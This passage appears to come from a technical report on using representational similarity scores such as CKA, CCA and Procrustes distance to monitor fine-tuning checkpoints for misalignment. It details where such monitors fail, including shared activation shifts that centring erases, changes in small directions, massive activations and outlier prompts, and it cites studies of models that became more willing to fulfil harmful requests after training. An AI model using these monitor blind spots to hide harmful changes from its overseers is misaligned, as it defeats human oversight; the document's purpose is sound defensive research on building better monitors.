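These results suggest the following procedure.

1. Fix the rank on benign runs, before looking at any harmful ones. Choose a point just before a clear drop in the singular values, and keep that rank for the reference and every checkpoint.
2. Recompute the overlap at ranks such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. If a change appears at only one rank, check whether two directions have swapped places. Keep the alarm on the rank fixed in advance, because picking the most striking rank afterwards raises the false positive rate.
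3. Report the chance value beside each score: max(k₁, k₂)/d for overlap in neuron space, k/(n − 1) for the mean squared correlation after keeping k components, and a shuffled baseline for Procrustes distance. Add the range of scores from benign runs.
4. Use debiased CKA, and do not use CCA without first cutting the rank far below the number of prompts. If the budget allows, use thousands of prompts instead of a hundred, from several subject areas.
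5. Estimate the sampling error by recomputing the score on many random halves of the prompts, using the same halves for every checkpoint. For a score that behaves roughly like an average, the spread across halves approximates the standard error of the full set. If several prompts are variants of one template, keep them together.

The usual bootstrap, which draws prompts with replacement, is risky for step 5. With 115 draws from 115 prompts, it produces 57 pairs of duplicates on average. Each pair puts two large self-similarities back into the off-diagonal part of the table, which restores roughly the inflation that debiasing removed. Halves drawn without replacement contain no duplicates. Xiong and colleagues recommend a bootstrap over inputs and neurons for CKD, but warn that it becomes unreliable when the distance is close to zero, as it is at the first few checkpoints of any run.

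## Harmful changes that the scores miss

Some changes that matter for safety barely affect CCA, CKA or Procrustes distance, in several cases as a direct result of how these scores are defined. Adding prompts makes a score more precise, but it can't restore information that the formula discards.

### A shift that all prompts share

One line of algebra explains why the centred scores cannot detect a shift that all prompts share. Let b be the vector that training adds to every prompt's activations. With **1** for a column of n ones, the new activation matrix is Y = X + **1**bᵀ. Subtracting each neuron's mean amounts to multiplying by H = I − **11**ᵀ/n. Since H**1** = 0,

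HY = HX + H**1**bᵀ = HX.

The vector b has dropped out, however large it was.

Researchers often describe misalignment as movement along a direction that many prompts share. Soligo and colleagues made up to half of a chat model's answers misaligned by adding one such direction to the activations at a middle layer. If the added vector is the same for every prompt, CKA between the original and the altered model is exactly 1 at that layer. Later layers are nonlinear and turn the uniform shift into one that varies with the prompt, so they would show a difference. This is another reason to compare the models at more than one layer.

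Real training is unlikely to move every prompt by exactly the same amount, and the scores can still detect the part that varies. Suppose all prompts move along one direction, by amounts that average 3 with a standard deviation of 1. The average squared shift is 3² + 1² = 10, and centring removes the 9. If the standard deviation were 0.3, centring would remove 99%. A developer can measure this share directly, because the total change splits into two parts:

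‖Y − X‖² = n‖b‖² + ‖HY − HX‖²,

where b is now the average shift over prompts. The centred scores have no access to the first part.

### What leaving out the centring costs

Skipping the centring does little to help CKA detect a shared shift if the activations already have a large mean. In a made-up layer, each prompt's activations consist of a common mean with a squared length of 9 and an individual part, perpendicular to the mean, with an average squared length of 1. The individual parts have a participation ratio of 5. If training then adds the same shift to every prompt's activations, with a squared length of 1 and perpendicular to both the mean and the individual parts, uncentred CKA falls only from 1 to 0.99999.

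This happens because the mean adds the same amount to every entry of the similarity table. The shift raises that amount from 9 to 10, which is almost the same as rescaling the whole table, and rescaling does not change CKA. If the starting mean had been zero, the same shift would have lowered uncentred CKA to 0.41.

The large mean also hides other changes. If training replaced the individual parts so that the centred tables had nothing in common, centred CKA would fall to 0, but uncentred CKA would still be 0.998. A few neurons with extremely large activations can similarly dominate the score.

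Uncentred Procrustes distance does little better in this example, because a rotation can line up the old mean with the new one. Only the change in the mean's length, from 3 to 3.16, then contributes to the squared distance, adding 0.026 per prompt. Without the rotation, the shift adds 1 per prompt to the squared Euclidean distance. Recording the average shift b separately, as direction-based monitors do, is therefore better than skipping the centring.

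Recording b also has a drawback, because activations drift in harmless training too. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained image classifiers on one task after another while replaying examples from earlier tasks. Accuracy on the first task held up, but the activations for a fixed set of images from that task drifted steadily. CKA was much more stable than the individual activation vectors. That stability is an advantage when the drift is harmless, but someone monitoring training cannot assume the drift is harmless.

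A program may also subtract the wrong mean. Some papers, including Ding et al.'s, write activation matrices with neurons in the rows instead of the columns. Code that mixes up the two conventions subtracts each prompt's average over neurons instead of each neuron's average over prompts, which leaves most shared shifts in place. One can detect this by adding the same random vector to every prompt's activations and checking whether the score changes.

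### Changes in small directions

The scores can miss a harmful change for reasons other than centring. Suppose one direction holds 50% of a layer's variance and fifty others hold 1% each. The table shows the scores between this layer and a copy with some directions deleted.

| Deleted | CKA | Mean CCA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One small direction | 0.9998 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
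| All fifty small directions | 0.990 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| The large direction | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance. If one direction holds half the variance and fifty others hold 1% each, the squares sum to 0.5² + 50 × 0.01² = 0.255, and the large direction contributes 0.25 of that. Deleting one small direction therefore lowers CKA by about 0.0002, and deleting all fifty lowers it by only 0.01, even though together they hold half the variance. Mean CCA weights all directions equally, so deleting any one of them lowers it by 0.02. Procrustes distance, computed here on the normalised matrices, depends on how much variance is deleted, so it is the same for deleting the large direction as for deleting all fifty small ones.

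A score's usefulness for an alarm depends on how far it moves compared with its normal variation in benign runs. The columns have different scales, so the 0.10 alone does not show that Procrustes distance is 500 times as sensitive as CKA.

Harmful training may strengthen a direction rather than delete it. If one small direction's variance grows tenfold, CKA falls to 0.985 and the Procrustes distance rises to 0.21. Mean CCA stays at exactly 1, as in the three-neuron example.

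Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out the general rule. They took five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains and replaced one principal component at a time with random noise of equal variance. If λₖ is that component's variance, then

CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ²/Σλᵢ²

and

normalised Bures similarity ≈ 1 − λₖ/Σλᵢ.

The angular Procrustes distance is the angle whose cosine is the normalised Bures similarity. It is even more sensitive to small components than the similarity itself, because an angle changes steeply when its cosine is near 1. In the layer described above, replacing one small direction with noise would lower CKA by 0.0004 and the Bures similarity by 0.01. The angle would be 0.14 radians, 9% of the way from identical to unrelated.

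Cloos and colleagues also tested whether a high score guarantees that the relevant information is present. They gradually adjusted random numbers until they scored as similar to the recordings. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. The artificial data reached a CKA near 1, but a decoder identified the attended feature less accurately from them than from the real recordings. For one set of recordings, the researchers searched for which scores can occur together. High Procrustes similarity always came with high CKA, but CKA could be high even when Procrustes similarity was much lower.

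Brain recordings differ greatly from language models, but the result probably carries over. Replacing the recordings with random Gaussian data whose components had the same variances hardly changed the order in which the scores picked up the components. So the effect seems to depend mainly on how unequal the variances are, which a developer can check for any layer. If a few components dominate, Procrustes distance is the safer choice.

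### How slowly CKA falls

CKA also responds weakly to small changes in general. Let K and L now be the centred similarity tables before and after training, and let e = ‖K − L‖/‖K‖ be the relative change. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AttnDiff*, prove that when e is below 1,

1 − CKA ≤ 2e².

The proof treats each table as a long list of numbers and scales both lists to length 1, which leaves them at most 2e apart. For lists of length 1, one minus the cosine is half the squared distance, so it is at most ½ × (2e)² = 2e².

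The paper calls this bound coarse, and simple geometry gives a tighter one. If L lies within a distance e‖K‖ of K, the sine of the angle between them is at most e, so 1 − CKA is at most 1 − √(1 − e²), or about e²/2. A 10% change in the similarity table can therefore lower CKA by at most about 0.005, and the table must change by at least 31% before CKA can fall below 0.95.

Measured values come close to this limit. *AttnDiff* uses 60 pairs of prompts in which one word is replaced by its opposite. It summarizes how each model's attention shifts between the two prompts, then compares the summaries across models. The table below compares Llama 2 7B with three models that others made by training it further. The last column is calculated from the tighter bound.

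| Model | Change in table (e) | 1 − CKA | Largest possible 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 0.078 | 0.0015 | 0.0030 |
| Code Llama | 0.163 | 0.0110 | 0.0133 |
| Llemma | 0.177 | 0.0144 | 0.0158 |

By the paper's count, Code Llama had 500 billion tokens of further training, yet its CKA with the original model is 0.989. This stability suits the paper's purpose of recognising stolen models even after fine-tuning, but a safety monitor needs a score that changes when training changes the model. The high values also depend partly on what is compared, which can matter more than the formula. When the team applied CKA to ordinary attention maps instead of the shifts between paired prompts, Code Llama scored 0.51 and Llemma 0.29.

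CKA falls slowly at first partly because of its scale. The angle arccos(CKA) grows roughly in proportion to e, so plotting it makes early changes easier to see, but the AUROC stays the same because the order of the checkpoints doesn't change. Setting a threshold from benign runs also makes small drops easier to recognize. If harmless checkpoints never fall below 0.9995, then 0.998 is a large drop. Neither step helps detect changes in small directions, because the large directions still determine which checkpoints have the lowest CKA.

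### Testing the scores against behaviour

The formulas show what a score can miss, but not how often this matters in real networks. Later tests of this followed the approach of Ding and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that a good score should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do and insensitive to other changes.

They began with a version of BERT, a 2018 language model, that has 12 layers of 768 neurons. They deleted a layer's principal components, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear probe on what remained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a deletion as detectable once the score showed a larger difference than it did between two BERT models trained from different random seeds, which fix random choices such as the starting weights. With nothing deleted from the last layer, the probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for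 guessing.

| Score | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

When CKA first changed detectably, only about 23 of the 768 components were left, and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

PWCCA did best here but worst in a test of whether the scores are insensitive to unimportant differences. Networks that differ only in their random seed behave much alike on familiar data, so their matching layers should score as similar. Ding and colleagues compared five pairs of such BERT models, layer by layer. PWCCA rated the seventh layers of two models as further apart than layer 7 and any other layer of the same model. CKA did much better, rating the two seventh layers as closer together than layer 7 and layer 4 or 10 of the same model. Procrustes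 distance was in between, rating the two seventh layers as closer only when the comparison was between layer 7 and a layer four or five away in the same model.

The team then replaced these intuitive tests with a numerical one. They chose the network or layer in each collection with the best accuracy on some task as the reference. They measured how far every other member was from the reference and how much its accuracy differed, then computed the rank correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 would mean that members further from the reference by the score always differed more in accuracy.

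| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Matching questions to answers (probe) | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Seed and layer | Film reviews (probe) | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | Film reviews (probe) | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
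| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Training seed, image classifiers | Corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.057 | not computed |

The probes measure what information a layer contains. The last four rows are closer to a safety monitor's purpose because they show how whole networks behave on out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs unlike their training data.

The word-overlap test is the most encouraging of these. It used 100 BERT models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models did about equally well on ordinary examples, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs of sentences with the same words but different meanings, such as "The judge saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the judge". Ding and colleagues computed the scores from activations on ordinary sentences only, yet all three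 scores correlated with accuracy on the misleading pairs. Activations on ordinary prompts can therefore carry some information about behaviour that those prompts do not trigger.

CKA's results in this test depended heavily on the layer. Its correlation fell from 0.658 at layer 7 to 0.192 at layer 12, while PWCCA's fell only from 0.647 to 0.574. From layer 8 onwards, PWCCA was significantly better than Procrustes distance, which was significantly better than CKA.

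No score was much use where both the pretraining and the fine-tuning seeds varied. For the questions about numbers, most layers showed no significant correlation. For the image classifiers, the correlations were close to zero when averaged over 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and snow, and negative for changes in contrast. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little across these networks, or that two sources of random variation are harder to separate than one. Klabunde and colleagues conclude more generally in their survey that one should not expect similarity of activations and similarity of behaviour to correlate. Two networks can behave alike with quite different activations, and a score may be invariant to a difference that changes behaviour.

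### What carries over to checkpoints of one run

CKA's insensitivity to small components certainly carries over to checkpoints of a single run, because it comes from the formula. The 97% figure does not carry over, because it depends on a threshold taken from networks trained with different seeds, and two checkpoints of one run are normally far more alike than two such networks. With a threshold from benign checkpoints, CKA would detect a deletion much earlier, and the other scores might too.

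The random-seed test matters much less here because all checkpoints of a run come from the same starting weights, so failing it is no reason to reject PWCCA for comparing checkpoints. The failure does suggest that PWCCA gives a lot of weight to directions that are mostly noise, which could still be a problem if noise shifts those directions during training.

The word-overlap test is the behavioural test most like fine-tuning a language model, because its models share their pretrained weights. Its reference also suits a monitor, since the team compared models with the most accurate one, much as a developer would compare each checkpoint with a starting model that behaves well. But a correlation of about 0.55 is too weak for an alarm. It was also measured across finished models, so it is little evidence of whether the score changes before behaviour does. In a single run, drift and misbehaviour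 can both increase with the number of training steps, which would produce a high correlation even if the two were unrelated. Only comparisons with benign runs can rule that out.

The near-zero correlations show that a score can work well for one behaviour and fail for another. They come from networks that differ more than checkpoints from a single run do, so the scores might still work within a run.

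### Newer benchmarks and language models

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of testing to 24 similarity measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. The language models are BERT, its smaller relative ALBERT and SmolLM2, a more recent model with 1.7 billion parameters. One of the benchmark's six tests roughly repeats the accuracy comparison of Ding and colleagues. Another compares models' individual answers instead of their overall accuracy, since two equally accurate models can make different mistakes.

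Three other tests are closer to a safety monitor's task, because they compare groups of networks that have learned different things. In one, some groups train on correct labels and others on labels that are partly or wholly random. A measure passes if it scores networks within a group as more similar than networks from different groups. The same design would suit emergent misalignment, with harmful runs as one group and their matched benign controls as the other.

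In the shortcut test, the training inputs contain an artificial feature that reliably indicates the right label for some groups and is random for others. The test inputs also contain the feature, with random values. Its presence is important because a network that relies on a shortcut may look like any other on inputs without it. Monitoring prompts can miss harmful changes for the same reason. The GPT-4o models that misbehaved mainly when asked to format the answer as a Python string might show little change on prompts without that request. The word-overlap result suggests they might still show a trace, but including prompts with varied formats and contexts is safer.

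All the networks in *ReSi* are classifiers, and the benchmark normally compares their last hidden layers. It doesn't test whether a score can detect harmful behaviour in a model that writes free text.

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied larger chat models, changing their instructions rather than their weights. They asked 17 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 100 ordinary questions, each with and without a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation). They counted the layers in which centred CKA between the two conditions fell below 0.95. In the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, instructions to adopt a persona, such as a Shakespearean actor, pushed CKA below that threshold in 50.3% of layers on average. Safety instructions did so in 7.3% of layers, not significantly more than the 4.9% for near-empty instructions such as "You are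 an AI."

Although CKA barely moved, the activations still contained clear information about the instruction. A linear probe on the difference in activations identified the type of system prompt with a mean accuracy of 97.8%, where chance was 21%. The probe may have learned to recognise individual prompts rather than types, but that would also require information about the instruction.

Usama and Chang conclude that the models register safety instructions without restructuring their computation. Centring could also explain the result. If a safety instruction adds roughly the same vector to every token's activations, the probe can detect that vector but centred CKA cannot. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the probe received the uncentred differences. The questions were also harmless, so there was little reason for a safety instruction to change the answers.

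CKA did reflect some changes in behaviour. Across the 17 models, those with more affected layers tended to give more varied answers under the different system prompts (a rank correlation of 0.761). But variety was measured by overlap in wording, which reflects style far more than safety. Using Procrustes distance would have made little difference, since its correlation with CKA in this experiment was 0.99.

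The most troubling result for a safety monitor is that opposite instructions can produce nearly the same pattern of CKA scores across layers. Usama and Chang compared safety instructions with one that told the model it had no restrictions, and found a mean correlation of 0.997 between their patterns. They take this to mean that both instructions engage the same computational pathways.

CKA would also give this result if the two instructions pushed the activations in opposite directions. Usama and Chang prove that the first-order effects of a small change cancel out of CKA, leaving an effect that depends on the square of the change. Adding a small change to the activations therefore lowers CKA by nearly as much as subtracting it. Like subspace overlap, CKA could fail to distinguish a training run that makes a model safer from one that makes it more dangerous.

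## Changes in the score that mean no change in behaviour

A monitor can also raise an alarm when the model behaves exactly as before. With linear CKA, one unusual prompt in a thousand can be enough to cause this. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about how linear CKA responds when the activations for some prompts all move in one direction and the rest stay where they are.

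### When some of the prompts move

Take a centred activation matrix X and leave a group S of its prompts in place. To the activations of every other prompt, add the same vector, with length c and direction v. As c grows, CKA between X and the altered copy approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² × √PR.

Here ρ is the share of prompts in S, so ρ/(1 − ρ) is the ratio of prompts that stayed to prompts that moved. The vector m is the mean activation of S, and E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the prompts' activations, so the middle factor is large only if S already lay far from the centre of the data. PR is the participation ratio of X, its effective number of directions.

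The limit doesn't depend on the direction v. Once the shift is large enough, the altered similarity table shows little except which group each prompt belongs to, so CKA measures only how well that grouping matches the original table.

After centring, it makes no difference which of the two groups moved, so the formula also covers a single outlier, with ρ = 1/n. If the outlier's squared length was average before it moved, the limit is √PR/(n − 1). With 1,000 prompts and a participation ratio of 50, that is about 0.007, even though the other 999 prompts have not moved.

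The limit applies to a shift that grows without bound, but CKA falls long before that. The table shows a made-up layer in which 1,000 prompts vary equally along 50 directions and one typical prompt moves in a new direction. Distances are in multiples of the length of a typical prompt's vector.

| Distance moved | CKA | Squared Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.985 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
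| 20 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.35 |
| No limit | 0.007 | 1.94 |

Debiased CKA stays at exactly 1 in this example because the shift changes only the moved prompt's similarity to itself, which debiasing leaves out. But if two prompts move together, their similarity to each other becomes very large, and debiasing keeps that term. If both move by 20 lengths, debiased CKA falls to about 0.24.

These changes need not affect a linear classifier that takes the layer's activations as input. If the classifier's weights w are perpendicular to v, then w · (x + cv) = w · x for any c, so it separates the prompts with the same margins as before.

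That guarantee covers only one classifier, but a language model has many later components that might use v. Most current models also rescale each token's activations to a standard length before the next computation, so a very long shift would shrink the rest of the signal. The theorem shows that CKA can be low while behaviour is unchanged, but not how often this happens during fine-tuning.

### Experiments with moved groups

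Davari and colleagues first tested the effect on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a cube in 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 from a second cube beside it, then moved the second cube away in a random direction. The points within each cube kept their arrangement and the cubes stayed separate, but CKA quickly fell below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11. Nonlinear CKA also fell, except in a version that compares only very close neighbours, which the team considers less informative in general.

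They then used a nine-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They fitted a linear classifier to the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 training images, and it was about 91% accurate. When they moved one class's activations in a direction that crossed none of the linear classifier's boundaries, CKA dropped towards 0 while the same classifier remained more than 90% accurate. Moving a single image's activations could also lower CKA drastically, but only at relatively large distances.

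Given these results, a low CKA means that some relations between samples must have changed, but the changed relations may all involve one sample. The score is often read more strongly. For example, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), which compares models trained on clean and noisy data, treats a low CKA as "definitive evidence" that the relations between samples have fundamentally changed.

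Davari and colleagues, and Qian and Pehlevan (2025) in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that CKA can change a lot while a network's function changes little. CKA is therefore weak evidence wherever anyone has a reason to influence it.

### High similarity between networks that differ in use

A high score also doesn't establish that two networks have learned similar features. Davari and colleagues compared three image classifiers with the same architecture. One had learned CIFAR10 normally, one had memorised the same images with random labels, and one was untrained. In the early layers, CKA between the normal network and each of the others was relatively high across five random seeds. But the filters in the first two layers looked drastically different, and linear probes showed that the three networks' early features differed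 in how useful they were for classifying images.

Early layers of image networks probably have high CKA because images with similar pixels still resemble each other after one or two layers of almost any filter. The same may be true of early layers in a language model, since prompts with similar words start from similar activations. High CKA in those layers would therefore give little reassurance about what the model has learned.

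*LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case in language models, where a small Qwen3 model was trained to imitate a larger one. Before this training, the two models' middle layers already had a CKA of 0.99, although the small model scored 24.5 on a set of maths problems and the large one 82.9. The high CKA depended on a handful of neurons with very large activations. When the small model was trained only to match the large one's activations, the cosine similarity kept rising, from 0.97 to 0.98, while the small model's maths score fell by about 35 points from its peak.

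### Massive activations

Such outliers are normal in language models. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as extreme, nearly constant values in a few fixed neurons, mostly at the first token of a text or at delimiters. They act as a built-in bias on attention, which combines information from different tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer, after which the affected token's activations are much the same whatever the input.

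Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that the first token's activations in the middle layers typically grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They also proved that in an activation matrix with a row for each token, a single direction holds at least r/(r + 1) of the energy, where r is the squared length of the first token's activation vector divided by the sum of the other vectors' squared lengths. In a text of 512 tokens where the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, that share is more than 99.9%.

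The effect of an outlier on a similarity score depends on whether both models have it. If only one does, CKA falls towards the small limit in the theorem. If both do, CKA rises towards 1 and barely reflects the other rows. Suppose two matrices each have 1,000 rows, and the ten rows for first tokens are 100 times as long as the others and point the same way in both matrices. CKA is then above 0.9999, with or without debiasing, even if the other 990 rows are unrelated. It stays above 0.9999 if training halves the size of the massive activations.

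For fine-tuning, the second case is more likely. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tracked two Pythia models through pretraining and found that the massive activations appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and persisted. The starting model and every checkpoint of a fine-tuning run would therefore usually share them, so the more likely error is a missed change.

A monitor that reads only the last token of each prompt avoids the first token but can still have the same problem, because the last token may be a delimiter, as in many chat formats. Centring removes whatever is constant across prompts, but if a value 1,000 times the typical size varies by 1%, the variation is still ten times the typical size. Neurons with large activations can also affect ordinary tokens. In the five models that Yang and colleagues examined, the most active neuron's average activation was 32 to 83 times that of the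 median neuron. Those averages include first tokens, so the ratio at ordinary tokens may be lower.

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) encountered both problems in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*. Averaging activations over all tokens gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for almost any two words, including random pairs, until the first token was left out. Even without that token, some scores showed less similarity between trained models than between untrained ones. The table compares the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5. Higher values mean greater similarity on all three scores.

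| Score | Trained models | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.11–0.12 | 0.95 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

The paper attributes the unexpected order of the CKA scores to a few very large dimensions in the trained models. This may be only part of the explanation, because the comparison used 24 pairs of concepts, few enough to inflate ordinary CKA. Neighbour overlap, which depends only on which inputs are closest to each other, gave the expected order.

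### Remedies and what they lose

The simplest remedy is to leave out the affected tokens, but finding them all takes care. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved the special token that marks the beginning of a text to the 16th position. That token still attracted disproportionate attention, and so did the new first token. In language models adapted for speech recognition, *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found tokens in the middle of the input that had massive activations in the same neurons as the first token. Measuring the length of every token's activation vector is therefore safer than dropping the first position and assuming the rest are normal. The monitor also can't detect changes in the tokens it leaves out, even though the model relies on them to control attention.

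A developer can instead drop the largest neurons from the score. When Yang and colleagues removed the top 1%, a cosine similarity between the two models' layers fell from 0.88 to 0.29. But these neurons also affect how well the models perform. Removing them from the training objective lowered the small model's final maths score from 11.3 to 5.6, and from 55.6 to 45.3 in a version that also trained on the large model's word predictions. *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that disabling a few outlier dimensions, less than 0.0001% of a model's parameters, significantly disrupted the BERT models it examined. A developer who drops such neurons from the score should record their sizes separately.

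Per-neuron scaling keeps every neuron but divides its activations by their standard deviation across prompts. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) recommends this after finding that a few "rogue" dimensions dominated cosine similarity in earlier language models. Low-variance neurons that carry mostly noise then count as much as any other. If each checkpoint uses its own standard deviations, the scaling also hides growth, since a neuron whose activations have doubled looks the same as before. Using the starting model's standard deviations throughout avoids this. Scaling does little to reduce the effect of an outlying prompt whose shift is spread over many neurons, because the prompt remains an outlier in each.

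Rank-based scores ignore sizes. Neighbour overlap is the average share of a prompt's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both matrices. In the example with 1,000 prompts and one outlier, it would be about 0.999 however far the outlier moved. But if harmful training pushed every medical prompt in the same direction, most of their nearest neighbours could stay the same, so neighbour overlap might hardly change, while CKA could fall. *All Bark and No Bite* also considers Spearman correlation, which ranks the neurons within each vector. Rogue dimensions tend to hold the highest or lowest ranks, so even a large change in their size may not change the ranking.

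### Whether the layers that change most matter most

A real and widespread change in activations can be unimportant for behaviour. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tested whether the layers that fine-tuning changes most are also the ones the new skill depends on. They fine-tuned all the weights of four models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on six datasets covering sentiment analysis, question answering and translation.

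They measured change by comparing each layer's attention patterns before and after fine-tuning, and by computing CKA for each layer. They measured importance with edge attribution patching, which estimates how much the correct answer's advantage would shrink if one connection carried the signal from a corrupted input, such as a film review with the emotional words masked. They kept the 400 highest-scoring connections. Actually replacing the signals on those connections lowered performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections, so the estimates do identify connections that matter.

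Changes in attention were spread over much of the network, while importance was concentrated in fewer layers. The layers that changed most were often not the most important ones, and Li and colleagues describe the relationship as weak. The largest changes measured by CKA were in roughly the last tenth of the layers for every model and task.

Late layers may change most partly because changes in earlier layers carry forward. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a change made halfway through the network can still be present at the end. A drop in CKA therefore shows where the activations differ, which may be well after where training altered the computation.

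All the tasks were harmless, and importance here means importance for the task, so the experiment can't identify the layers that matter for misalignment. The results are still a reason not to choose a monitor's layer by where the score drops furthest. An alarm based on the lowest CKA over all layers would mostly respond to the last few, whether or not they were relevant. Steering experiments such as those of Soligo and colleagues are a better guide.

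### Checks for an operator

When CKA drops, an operator can first test whether a few prompts are responsible by recomputing the score with each prompt left out in turn. This needs no further model runs, because removing a prompt only deletes one row and one column from each similarity table. If leaving out one prompt raises CKA from 0.34 to nearly 1, that prompt accounts for the drop.

This check can miss groups of outliers. In the example with 1,000 prompts, moving two prompts by 20 lengths in the same direction lowers ordinary CKA to 0.18, and removing either one raises it only to 0.34. It also helps to leave out whole subjects and templates, and to remove the 1% of prompts that moved furthest. Listing each prompt's length relative to the median, in both the reference and the checkpoint, also reveals shared outliers that keep the score high.

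Davari and colleagues advise using several similarity measures and relating each result to the kind of similarity it captures. The measures must differ in what they can detect. Usama and Chang, for example, supplemented CKA with activation patching, which tests whether activations affect the output. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) pairs CKA with the overlap of each input's five nearest neighbours, a more informative combination for finding outliers:

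| CKA | Neighbour overlap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays high | A few prompts moved, or a whole group moved together |
| Stays high | Falls | Large neurons or tokens that both models share hide a wider change |
| Falls | Falls | Many prompts changed in relation to one another |
| Stays high | Stays high | Little relative change, though all prompts may have shifted together |

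The operator should then read the prompts that drive the drop. If they share only an unusual final token or great length, the cause is probably technical. If they share a subject or a context, the drop may be the only sign of a narrow but dangerous change. The GPT-4.1 models of Dubiński and colleagues, for instance, misbehaved mainly when a question mentioned class materials, and a monitoring set might contain only one or two such prompts. Automatic outlier removal would discard them. It is safer to test the checkpoint on the prompts behind the drop, and on close variants of them, before removing any from the set.

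## Tests on misaligned training runs

A monitor's error rates have to be measured on models that really became misaligned. A study tests detection if it checks whether the score separates dangerous checkpoints from safe ones, including safe checkpoints from harmless training. It tests prediction if the researchers compute the score first and compare it with later behaviour. Several studies do neither and only describe the score in a finished model. Such a description can suggest what a monitor should measure, but it doesn't show how often the monitor would be wrong.

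### CKA on harmful and harmless prompts

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used CKA to study models that became less safe after training on harmless data. They fine-tuned the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on 10,000 worked solutions to problems in maths, code and general reasoning. The share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the smaller model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the larger one. This effect, reasoning-induced misalignment, arises from training data that contain nothing harmful, unlike emergent misalignment.

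To find the layers involved, the team ran 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts through each model before and after training. For each layer they computed

ratio = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts).

A ratio above 1 means that training changed the layer's activations more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. The table shows five of the 3B model's 36 layers, which are numbered from 0.

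| Layer | CKA, harmful prompts | CKA, harmless prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.989 | 0.995 | 2.17 |
| 6 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 2.21 |
| 14 | 0.929 | 0.918 | 0.87 |
| 23 | 0.819 | 0.920 | 2.27 |
| 35 | 0.459 | 0.472 | 1.02 |

Zhu and colleagues think the layers around 23, where the ratio peaks, determine whether the model refuses. But layer 6 has almost the same ratio, although it barely changed. A ratio of two tiny distances is very unstable. If CKA on harmless prompts at layer 2 were 0.993 instead of 0.995, the ratio there would fall from about 2.2 to 1.6. Zhu and colleagues dismiss the early layers as noise, which is reasonable when a person is reading the table, but an automatic alarm would need a minimum distance as well as a ratio. The last layer changed the most, but about equally for both kinds of prompt.

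In the 7B model the peak was lower, with ratios of 1.25 to 1.50 in layers 15 to 19. Some of the excess over 1 could be bias, because the team used ordinary CKA with far fewer prompts than neurons. In the Gaussian example from the section on prompts, the measured distance is the true distance multiplied by one minus the chance level. If the chance level were 0.05 for the harmful prompts and 0.30 for the harmless ones, equal true changes would give a ratio of 1.36. Recomputing the ratios with debiased CKA would show how much of the excess is bias.

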